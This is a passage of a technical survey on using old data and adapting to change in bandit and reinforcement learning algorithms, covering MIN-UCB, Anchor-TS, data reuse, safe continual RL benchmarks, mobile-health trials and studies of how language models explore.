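
Earlier data on the best arm don't appear in this bound, and they can increase regret at first. Suppose the company has so many records of page B that its margin is negligible, but none of A or C. A and C then have higher indices than B until their margins shrink. By the same rough calculation, UCB would show only A and C to the first 1,900 or so visitors, losing about 226 clicks. Showing them all three pages equally often would lose about 190.

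### The inertia of old averages

Now suppose a page had a click rate of 0.6 among 1,000 earlier visitors, but its click probability has since fallen to 0.4. A rival page has 0.5. Ignoring confidence margins, the learner prefers the first page until its pooled average falls below 0.5. After n new showings, the pooled average is

(1,000 × 0.6 + n × 0.4) / (1,000 + n)

which reaches 0.5 at n = 1,000. In general, with N old samples, the number of new plays is

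n = N · (old mean − rival's mean) / (rival's mean − present mean)

This inertia grows in proportion to N. With 100,000 old samples, the learner needs 100,000 new plays, although about 921 would be enough to tell 0.4 from 0.5 with a 1% chance of each kind of error.

Each new play loses the rival's mean minus the present mean, so the total loss is N · (old mean − rival's mean). That is 100 clicks for 1,000 old samples and 10,000 clicks for 100,000. The total doesn't depend on how bad the page has become. With 1,000 old samples, a page that now gets no clicks loses the 100 clicks in 200 showings, while a page with a click rate of 0.49 loses them in 10,000.

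Old data that make an arm look too bad are harder to correct, because the learner may never play the arm again. Suppose a page had a click rate of 0.4 among N earlier visitors and has since improved to 0.6, while the rival stays at 0.5. Until the learner shows the page again, its pooled UCB index is 0.4 + √(2 ln t / N), which reaches 0.5 when t = exp(0.005N). This takes about 150 visitors with 1,000 old samples and about 5 × 10²¹ visitors with 10,000.

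The records may also be false rather than outdated. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) shows that fake records added before deployment can mislead a warm-started learner even if all later feedback is genuine.

### MIN-UCB

Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, requires a bias bound b for each arm, a known limit on how far the arm's earlier mean reward can lie from its present one. It calculates two indices for every arm:

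new-data index = average of new rewards + √(2 ln(2t/δₜ) / n)

pooled index = average of all rewards + √(2 ln(2t/δₜ) / (n + N)) + b · N / (n + N)

Here n is the number of new plays, N is the number of old samples and δₜ sets the accepted probability of failure in round t. The last term is the most that outdated samples can distort the pooled average. With high probability, both indices are at least as high as the arm's present mean, so the smaller one is too. MIN-UCB takes the smaller index for each arm and plays the arm with the highest result.

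Suppose the website has had 10,000 new visitors, 100 of whom saw page C and clicked at a rate of 0.4. Another 5,000 visitors saw page C earlier. With UCB1's margins, page C's index from the new data alone is 0.83, and page B's index is about 0.65 if B has had most of the traffic.

| Earlier click rate of page C | Bias bound | Pooled index | Index used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
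| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

In the top two rows, the old data are enough to keep page C from being shown. In the third, the bias bound is too loose to rule the page out. In the last, the old click rate is misleading, and MIN-UCB falls back on the new data.

MIN-UCB's regret is of order

Σ max(ln T / Δ(a) − saving(a), Δ(a))

where

saving(a) = N(a) · Δ(a) · (1 − ω(a)/Δ(a))² and ω(a) = b(a) + old mean − present mean

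If ω is at least as large as the gap, the saving is zero and the bound is the same as for ordinary UCB. With 1,000 earlier visitors per page and a bias bound of 0.05, the savings are:

| Earlier click rate | Saving for page A, in clicks | Saving for page C, in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 lower than now | 100 | 200 |
| Same as now | 25 | 113 |
| 0.05 higher than now | 0 | 50 |

The effect of an error in the data depends on its direction. Data that underestimate a bad arm's reward help the learner reject that arm, so the learner tries it fewer times than it would with accurate data.

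Cheung and Lyu prove a nearly matching lower bound, but the earlier data improve the guarantee only slightly. With the proof's constants, which allow for noisier rewards than clicks, the guarantee lets MIN-UCB show page C to about 46,200 of a million visitors. Data from the 1,000 earlier visitors lower that limit by at most 1,000.

The old data must be much better to improve a bound that holds for all gaps. Ignoring logarithms, they improve the usual √(KT) bound only if the bias bound is below about √(K/T), which is 0.0017 for three pages and a million visitors. Even with no bias, the company would need data from a million earlier visitors per page to halve the √(KT) bound.

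In simulations with four arms and 10,000 old samples per arm, MIN-UCB had much lower regret than ordinary UCB when the bias bound was tight. As the bound loosened, MIN-UCB's regret rose to the level of ordinary UCB and stayed there. An algorithm that always used the pooled index did much worse when the bound was loose.

### Why the learner needs a bias bound

Cheung and Lyu prove that a learner can't find out for itself whether the old data are still accurate without losing the benefit of those data. Without a bound on the bias in the old data, no learner can beat ordinary UCB when the data are right and also match it when they are wrong.

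To see why, suppose the company has unlimited records in which page B has a click rate of 0.6 and page C has a rate of 0.4. These rates may still be correct, or page C's rate may have risen to 0.62, making it the best page. The records are identical in both cases, so a learner can tell them apart only by showing page C again. But a learner that benefits from the records does so by showing page C less often.

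If the learner shows page C to only 20 of a million visitors, their clicks are typically about seven times as probable on the unchanged site as on the changed one. By the reasoning behind the Lai–Robbins lower bound, the learner would then also stop that early on the changed site with a probability of very roughly 1 in 7. It would lose about 20,000 clicks each time it did, so its average loss on the changed site from stopping early would be about 2,800 clicks. If the records are right, showing page C about 140 times, the Lai–Robbins minimum, loses only 24 more clicks than showing it 20 times.

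The formal result uses two arms whose means differ by T^(−β), with β below 1/2. If a learner improves on ordinary UCB by any power of T when the old data are right, its regret on a suitably changed problem is at least of order T^(1−β). This bound is larger than √T and holds however many old samples the learner has.

The same obstacle arises when identifying the best arm with a stated confidence. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) proves that, without a bound on the old data's bias, an algorithm that uses the old data can need more new samples than one that ignores it. The paper's algorithm, LUCB-H, also computes confidence bounds with and without the old data, then uses the smaller upper bound and the larger lower bound for each arm.

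A company therefore has to get the bias bound from somewhere else. Cheung and Lyu point to methods that estimate it by cross-validation or with several statistical models. The company could also calculate it from a known limit on how fast click probabilities change. If no click probability can move by more than 0.001 a day, records that are 50 days old have a bias bound of 0.05.

### Thompson sampling with old data

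Thompson sampling is the main alternative to UCB. The learner keeps a probability distribution, called the posterior, over each arm's mean and updates it with each reward. In every round it draws one value from each posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. Old data are easy to include because they can set the starting distribution. But earlier work has shown that regret can grow in proportion to T if this distribution gives very little probability to the arms' true means.

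Taking the smaller of two values doesn't work here. A UCB index is meant to be too high, whereas a random draw can fall on either side of the true mean, so taking the smaller draw could make the best arm look too bad. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, use the middle one of three values instead:

- the average of the arm's new rewards
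- a draw from a posterior based only on new rewards
- a draw from a posterior based on old and new rewards, shifted upwards by b · N / (n + N)

The Anchor-TS algorithm plays the arm with the highest middle value. If the old data are badly wrong, the pooled draw is usually an outlier and has little influence. The upward shift protects a good arm that the old data underestimate, since the learner might otherwise play it too rarely to correct the error.

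The regret bound multiplies the amount of earlier data on a bad arm by 1 − 3ω/Δ. This factor is smaller than MIN-UCB's unless ω is zero. For page C with ω = 0.05, it is 25%, compared with 56% for MIN-UCB. However, old data on the best arm also reduce this bound, without a discount. This matters because a company's records often come from a policy that already favoured good actions.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested ten arms over 10,000 rounds and averaged the results of 50 runs. The best arm had a mean of 0.8 and the others had 0.5. In the main test with misleading data, 2,000 earlier samples came from distributions in which the best arm had a mean of 0.5 and the others had 0.6. Anchor-TS had lower regret than MIN-UCB, and lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling without old data, whether the old samples were spread evenly or concentrated on one arm. It also had the lowest regret in most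 tests with accurate old data. When every arm had plenty of accurate old data, simpler pooling methods had no regret, while Anchor-TS had a little because it needs some new data.

When the gap was only 0.1, MIN-UCB did worse than ordinary UCB even with accurate old data. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the best arm's reduced index, the same effect that made UCB neglect page B in the earlier example.

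The researchers always set the bias bound at or above the true bias, so these results don't show how Anchor-TS behaves when the bound is too low. Some of its advantage also doesn't come from old data, since it explores less than ordinary Thompson sampling and beat it even without any.

The amount of old data can change which method is best. *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a contextual bandit with 200 new rounds and a biased source of old data. With 20 or 50 old samples, a method that weighs expected loss against the information gained did better than Thompson sampling, UCB and a greedy rule. With 100, the starting estimates were already accurate, and UCB did best.

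### When change continues after launch

MIN-UCB and Anchor-TS allow for one difference between the old data and the present, but both rely on every mean staying fixed after launch. Suppose click probabilities move by up to 0.001 a day and the company starts with a bias bound of 0.05. After 100 days, the true difference from the old data could be 0.15. The pooled index may then be too low for an arm that has improved. The index based on new data fails too, because it averages rewards from all 100 days.

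The company could raise the bias bound by 0.001 a day and keep only a sliding window of new data, although the theorems don't cover this. Even if the old click rates were still correct, after 50 days the records of page A would no longer reduce the number of trials needed, because the bound would have reached page A's gap of 0.1. The records of page C would stop helping after 150 days.

If the direction of the drift is predictable, a learner can correct old rewards instead of discarding them. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) converts each past reward into an estimate of what it would be now. For example, if page C's click probability has been rising by 0.001 a day, the method adds 0.05 to a result from 50 days ago. It gives a result less weight when the correction is less certain. For seasonal changes, it reuses data from similar points in the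 cycle.

After an abrupt change, the detectors described earlier usually discard all the data collected before it. That wastes data if old conditions return, as weekday traffic does after a weekend. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, study what a learner can safely keep. Their learner predicts a single noisy quantity over T rounds. The quantity's mean changes S times but takes only M different values. If the learner starts afresh after each change, its total error is of order √(ST). If it could recognize each value and reuse all the matching data, the error would be of order √(MT). With a million rounds, 1,000 changes and four values, these expressions are about 31,600 and 2,000.

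Their algorithm, Exposure-Capped Reuse (ECR), works as follows:

1. A change detector divides the past into blocks.
2. In each round, ECR compares the average of every old block with the average since the last alarm. A block is compatible if the difference is small enough to be due to noise.
3. ECR predicts the average of the current data and all compatible blocks that it hasn't yet retired.
4. Each time it uses a block, it adds 1/W to that block's exposure, where W is the total number of samples in the average. It retires the block once its exposure reaches a fixed limit.

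The limit is necessary because a detector always reacts late, so some data from after a change end up in the block from before it. This error may be too small for the compatibility test to detect, but it adds up if ECR uses the block repeatedly. Gafni and colleagues construct a case in which the total error without a limit grows at least as fast as T^(5/8), up to a logarithmic factor, instead of √T.

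ECR matches the √(MT) rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of changes is at most of order √T. No algorithm can do so when changes are much more frequent, because each change causes an unavoidable delay. In simulations, ECR's error grew as T^0.54, compared with T^0.73 for starting afresh. On recordings from an electronic nose, a set of gas sensors exposed to three concentrations of a chemical, ECR also did better than starting afresh, discounting by age or averaging stored models.

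This learner observes the quantity in every round, whatever it predicts. A bandit learner would have to play an arm again to test whether the arm's old data were compatible. Gafni and colleagues leave the extension to bandit problems for future work.

### The drop when a pretrained agent starts acting

In deep reinforcement learning, a warm start usually means training a neural network on recorded experience and then letting it keep learning by acting, which is called offline-to-online reinforcement learning. During the offline phase, the agent can't check its guesses about actions missing from the records. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common offline method, therefore lowers its value estimates for the policy's own actions relative to its estimates for actions in the data.

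Performance often collapses soon after the agent starts acting. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the fall from the initial success rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 online steps. It studied simulated robots that walked through mazes, operated kitchen appliances or manipulated objects by hand. When CQL trained only on new experience, its success rate often fell sharply. Mixing the old data into training made the early phase more stable. Keeping CQL's pessimism during online learning did not improve final performance and sometimes worsened it.

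Several existing remedies didn't reliably prevent the collapse. They included updating the network more often, collecting data with the unchanged policy before learning from it, and using a milder form of pessimism. A penalty on changes to the value estimates slowed those changes, but the collapse still happened.

Cho and colleagues therefore restrict the policy itself. Their method, ANCHOR, maximizes

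estimated value − β · (Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current policy from the pretrained one)

and reduces β steadily to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps. This substantially reduced the collapse. After 400,000 steps, the average success rate over six tasks was 96%, compared with 84% for the best alternative and 62% for CQL. Keeping β constant also protected early performance but could limit later improvement. These figures somewhat favour ANCHOR, because the researchers chose its best settings for each task and mostly used published settings for the other methods.

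An anchor can also slow the agent's adaptation to change. In Cho and colleagues' regret bound, each step under the anchor adds the difference in performance between the best policy and the pretrained one. If the environment has changed since the data were recorded, that difference may be large. At 0.1 per step, 80,000 anchored steps would add 8,000 to the bound. ANCHOR had little benefit when the pretrained policy almost always failed, and Cho and colleagues didn't test it with changing dynamics or strict safety limits.

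The collapse also occurs with methods other than CQL. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that online training with implicit Q-learning lowered performance in most of its simulated movement tasks. In one of them, a hopping robot, performance dropped drastically but had risen above its starting level after a million steps. The final score alone would not show this drop, which on a real robot could mean repeated falls. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore analyses stability, the preservation of earlier performance, separately from plasticity, the capacity to improve.

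A changed environment also affects how cautious the pretrained policy should be. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on the same data with different degrees of caution. The most cautious policy did best when the online task matched the data, but the most optimistic did best when the task had different dynamics and rewards. The paper's method, HiP3, keeps several of these policies and uses a contextual bandit to choose one at each step. It had the best average performance on both kinds of task.

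## Results in simulators, field trials and language-model agents

Most of the theorems so far cover a limited number of states and actions, or outcomes that vary smoothly. Practical systems often use neural networks, which have far fewer guarantees, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The quadcopter flights with ETSO and SPIN's forecasts for simulated diabetes patients were small experiments of this kind. Newer benchmarks expose neural networks to a series of abrupt changes and record unsafe behaviour throughout.

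### Simulated robots that break or change tasks

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) compared eight algorithms in three simulations. In the first, a two-legged "half-cheetah" earns reward for running but incurs a cost for every step above 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, it loses a leg or gets one back. In the second, a four-legged "ant" loses two legs at a time. In the third, a robot arm has to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, without tipping over a mug of coffee in its way. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

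The table shows five of the algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard deep reinforcement learning method that ignores cost. CPO (constrained policy optimization) limits the estimated cost at every policy update, and CPPO-PID applies an adjustable penalty to cost, like the primal-dual algorithms. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. Safe EWC, Coursey and colleagues' method, adds EWC to PPO and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Forgetting is the share of an agent's earlier improvement on a task that has been lost when the task returns.

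| Method | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: forgetting | Half-cheetah: cost | Mug: success rate | Mug: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,000 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,000 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,800 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,100 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,000 |

On the half-cheetah, the three cost-aware methods had 92% to 95% less cost than PPO and earned 22% to 28% less reward. Safe EWC had the lowest cost, but its results varied too much for its lead over CPO to be reliable. On the ant, Safe EWC had 97% less cost than PPO and earned 18% less reward.

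A speed limit is a lenient safety test, because a robot that runs badly is usually slow enough to be safe. A method that replayed old experience had a low safety cost on the half-cheetah (667) mainly because it barely learned to run. The mug test is harder, and no method did well on both cost and task success. CPPO-PID and Safe EWC kept the cost down but seldom completed the tasks. CPO almost matched PPO's success rate at 61% of its cost, but the difference in cost is uncertain because the standard deviation of PPO's cost was more than twice its mean.

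Violations rose when the task changed, even though the safety rule stayed the same. CPO's violations jumped when the arm first moved from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. Outdated data can't explain this, because CPO learns only from its latest experience. A change detector could not have prevented the jump either, since the policy was already unsafe when the new task began. The agent needed a safe default, which the benchmark does not provide.

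Coursey and colleagues also tried using EWC to protect mainly the weights associated with low cost, so that the network could unlearn unsafe behaviour. This version had about the same cost as PPO with ordinary EWC on all three benchmarks. In another test, they added the cost penalty to the network's loss function instead of the reward. The half-cheetah results then matched those of PPO with EWC to the last printed digit. The penalty probably had no effect at all, rather than being too weak, as Coursey and colleagues suggest. A recorded cost is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change how the weights are updated.

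These tests were easier than many real situations, because the agents could observe the cost at every step and the researchers assumed that task changes were known. But they were harder than the theory allows in one respect, because the same actions no longer have the same effects after the half-cheetah loses a leg and commands to the missing joints do nothing. None of the eight algorithms stops learning after the first task, so the results don't show whether continued learning was safer than keeping an old policy.

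### Failure to notice change and loss of the ability to learn

An agent may do badly after a change because it hasn't noticed the change, or because its network has lost plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. One way to tell which is to train a fresh network on the same experience from the new conditions. If the fresh network learns well and the old one doesn't, the old one has lost plasticity.

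*Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which PPO controlled an ant-like robot while the ground's friction kept changing. At first the robot adjusted its gait to each new surface, but over a long period of training it adapted less and less. Combining a penalty on large weights with continual backpropagation, which regularly resets little-used parts of the network, reduced the problem. Erasing past data, as when restarting a bandit algorithm, would not be enough here because the old network would remain.

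*Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark for methods that preserve plasticity, describes loss of plasticity as more severe the more the environment changes. An agent that has coped with its first few changes may therefore fail to cope with later ones of the same size. EWC can make this worse because every completed task adds another penalty on changing the network. Coursey and colleagues note that EWC's capacity to learn new tasks diminishes over time.

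An agent can also learn poorly for reasons other than a changing environment. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise in their observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observation noise increased. Noise sometimes sped up plasticity loss on harder tasks but could help sustain plasticity on easier ones. In the most difficult settings, the main problem was unstable value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity, so an operator can't choose a remedy from a drop in performance alone.

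Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the spread of an agent's random actions significantly affects how much plasticity PPO loses. A safety limit that narrows this spread might therefore affect later learning as well as immediate harm, but that would need a separate test.

### Mobile health and other deployments

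HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to be more active. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes the app's algorithm as a contextual bandit that uses Thompson sampling. At each decision point, the algorithm sets the probability of sending an activity suggestion, based on information such as the time of day, the weather and the user's recent activity.

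The first trial, HeartSteps V1, had 37 sedentary adults and lasted six weeks, with five decision points a day, according to *Online structural kernel selection for mobile health* (2021). That is at most 210 decisions per person and 7,770 in total. In the earlier calculation for page C, distinguishing a success rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6 took 231 trials. The comparison is rough because HeartSteps measures steps in the half hour after each decision rather than successes and failures, but it suggests that an algorithm learning from one person's data alone would struggle to detect a moderate change in that person's response within six weeks.

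The developers dealt with this by carrying data over from one trial to the next. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) explains that V1 explored at random throughout, without an online learning algorithm. The researchers used its data to help design an algorithm that learned online during the second trial, V2. They simplified that algorithm to make its estimates less variable, but this probably introduced bias because the participants differed from those in V1 and from one another. This is the warm-start problem from the previous section, except that here no limit on the bias is known.

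HeartSteps has a plausible safe default, since the app can always send nothing. The possible harm from a single trial is also small, at worst an unwelcome notification. But the number of steps someone takes in the next half hour doesn't measure whether they are getting tired of notifications and about to ignore the app. A learner that observes only step counts therefore can't keep this fatigue within a limit.

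Comparing one HeartSteps trial with the next can't show whether online adaptation did better than a fixed policy, because the researchers changed the algorithm or the protocol each time, and the questionnaires also differed. A proper comparison would randomly assign people to an adapting or a fixed policy during the same period.

*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes earlier health apps that also used bandit algorithms. MyBehavior chose activity and diet suggestions with Exp3, while another app chose among ten kinds of stress-management strategy with a UCB method. Exp3 guarantees only low static regret, so MyBehavior might not adapt to a user whose preferences shift. The paper also questions whether these algorithms' reward models were correct, partly because users' responses may change over time.

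Tests of recommendation bandits under change often use recorded data or simulators. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) tested a method that sets a bandit's starting estimates according to the current time. The method had lower regret on three datasets than resetting the estimates to zero at the start of each period. *Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025) compared discounted and sliding-window UCB in a simulator built from data, under no change, abrupt change and gradual change.

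Bandits that manage computer systems combine more of the mechanisms. *ParetoBandit* (2026) chooses which language model should answer each request. It starts from earlier data, discounts old results because providers may change their models without notice, and adjusts a penalty on spending to stay within a long-run budget. The paper recommends tuning the discount and the exploration margin together. The cost in this setting is a known price, which is much easier to observe than harm to a user. *NCCL-BOT* (2026), which tunes communication between processors in a computing cluster, also discounts old results when the best setting changes, and measures performance against the best setting at each moment.

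There appears to be no published field trial that shows an adapting learner beating a fixed policy under changing conditions while staying within a stated safety limit. The mobile-health trials show that online bandits can operate with real users, which is a much weaker result.

### Whether language models keep exploring

A language model can act as a bandit learner if it makes each choice from a prompt that lists its past choices and rewards. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested three models this way for 100 rounds, with one option rewarded 75% of the time and the other 25%. At the least random settings, the models chose the better option in 95% to 98% of rounds. Gemini 2.5 averaged 74.2 rewards, close to the 75 expected from always choosing the better option.

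That works very well when nothing changes, but it leaves little data for noticing that the weaker option has improved. If that option's success rate rose from 25% to 95%, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a learner would need about 19 trials of it to tell the two rates apart with a 1% chance of each kind of error. At two trials per 100 rounds, that would take about 950 rounds. Making the model's output more random didn't solve the problem. At the most random setting, Gemini's average fell to 50 rewards, no more than random choice would earn, partly because some of its answers were invalid.

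Training language models on bandit problems can improve their exploration without making it reliable when rewards change. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that trained models could match UCB and Thompson sampling on problems with fixed rewards. But some stopped trying an option too early after a few poor results, so they might never detect a later improvement in that option.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested language models on a four-armed bandit whose mean rewards drifted for 300 rounds. The means started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and moved randomly with a pull towards 50. By their formula, the leading arm's expected advantage over the next best fell from 20 to about 9 by round 50. The models chose the arm with the highest average reward so far most often at roughly that point. UCB's rate of choosing that arm had a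 similar early peak, while human players' rate was steadier.

The 31 human players had the lowest regret. Models that reasoned before answering did much better than those that didn't, and some, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, came close to the humans and outperformed UCB, Thompson sampling and a rule that sometimes plays a random arm. The reasoning models still showed almost no tendency to seek out the arms they were most uncertain about. Each model played only 15 times, on three sets of rewards drawn in advance, so the exact ranking may not hold under other patterns of drift.

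The standard algorithms in this comparison were developed for fixed rewards, so outperforming them under drift doesn't show that a language model would outperform sliding-window UCB. No published study seems to compare the two on a bandit problem with changing rewards.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested how Centaur, a language model meant to imitate human participants in psychology experiments, responds to a sudden reversal. One option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 rounds. Over the remaining 50 rounds, a player who stayed with the originally better option would expect 30 fewer rewards than one who switched immediately. Centaur's choices shifted only in some runs, even though its training data included a similar task. In *Reflection-Bench* (2024), every model tested failed to recognize that the rewarded option switched every two steps.

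Language models do better when a change is easy to detect. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models had to sort cards by a hidden rule that changed without notice, and at least two of them did so accurately and consistently. The feedback was always right, so a single "incorrect" on a rule that had been working was strong evidence of a change, whereas a single failure in a bandit with random rewards is very weak evidence of one.

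### Current models under hidden rule changes

The most recent test used newer models and let them decide how much to explore. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models 256 simulated tasks in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each task, the agent chose one of four actions, ranging from the mildest intervention to the strongest. The best action depended on a hidden rule, such as a weighted sum of several measurements. Partway through, another measurement replaced one in the rule, and a third began to have the opposite effect.

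This task is easier than a bandit problem because the agent can invent test cases and see what every action would earn, without affecting its score. A score of 0 matches random choice and 100 is perfect. The column on changes combines the share of real changes that the agent reported with the share of its reports that were correct.

| Model | Score | Changes identified | Probes per task | Earlier probes repeated after the change |
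|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7% | 88 | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6% | 99 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 44.5% | 113 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9% | 42 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0% | 23 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 6.3% | 5 | 0.2 |

The six models that had learned something before the change lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after it. By the end, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Without a change, scores were 6.2 points higher on average, although GPT-6 Sol's was almost the same.

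Much of this happened because agents didn't notice that the rule had changed. In 36% of the relevant tasks, they described the rule in exactly the same way before and after the change. GPT-6 Luna did so in 66%, and rarely repeated an old probe to check whether the result still held. Agents were better at noticing that a different measurement now mattered than at noticing that a familiar one now had the opposite effect.

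The agents had less trouble learning from evidence than collecting it. When Wang and colleagues let them keep a record of all past cases, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. Qwen3.8-27B did worse, apparently because it relied on old cases that no longer applied. A longer memory can therefore have the same drawback as a long window in a bandit algorithm.

Requiring more exploration raised the average number of probes from 34 to 54 per task, but scores fell by 2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents probably chose uninformative probes, though they didn't measure probe quality directly. The starting average of 34 matches their main results only if GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are left out, so the finding may not apply to these two models, which were the best. It also doesn't contradict the theory of forced exploration, because in that theory the algorithm fixes both the trials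 and the test for change, while the language models had to choose both themselves.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, describes another risk for agents that summarize their experience to save space. A summary can drop the few observations that reveal a change, and can still sound confident when its advice is no longer correct. The survey adds that many studies of language-model agents lack numerical rewards, a controlled set of actions or a comparison with an agent that has no memory. Without these, good performance after a change may only mean that the model recognized a familiar task.

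These bandit and rule-learning tests measure adaptation but not safe exploration, because none required the language model to stay above a baseline or within a safety limit. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) found that the models it studied chose actions less well than a simple linear regression, but were useful for suggesting candidates when there were too many possible actions to try. Open-ended actions would make safety harder still, because the conservative algorithms described earlier assume a fixed list of actions, whereas a language model can keep suggesting new ones that have no past results.
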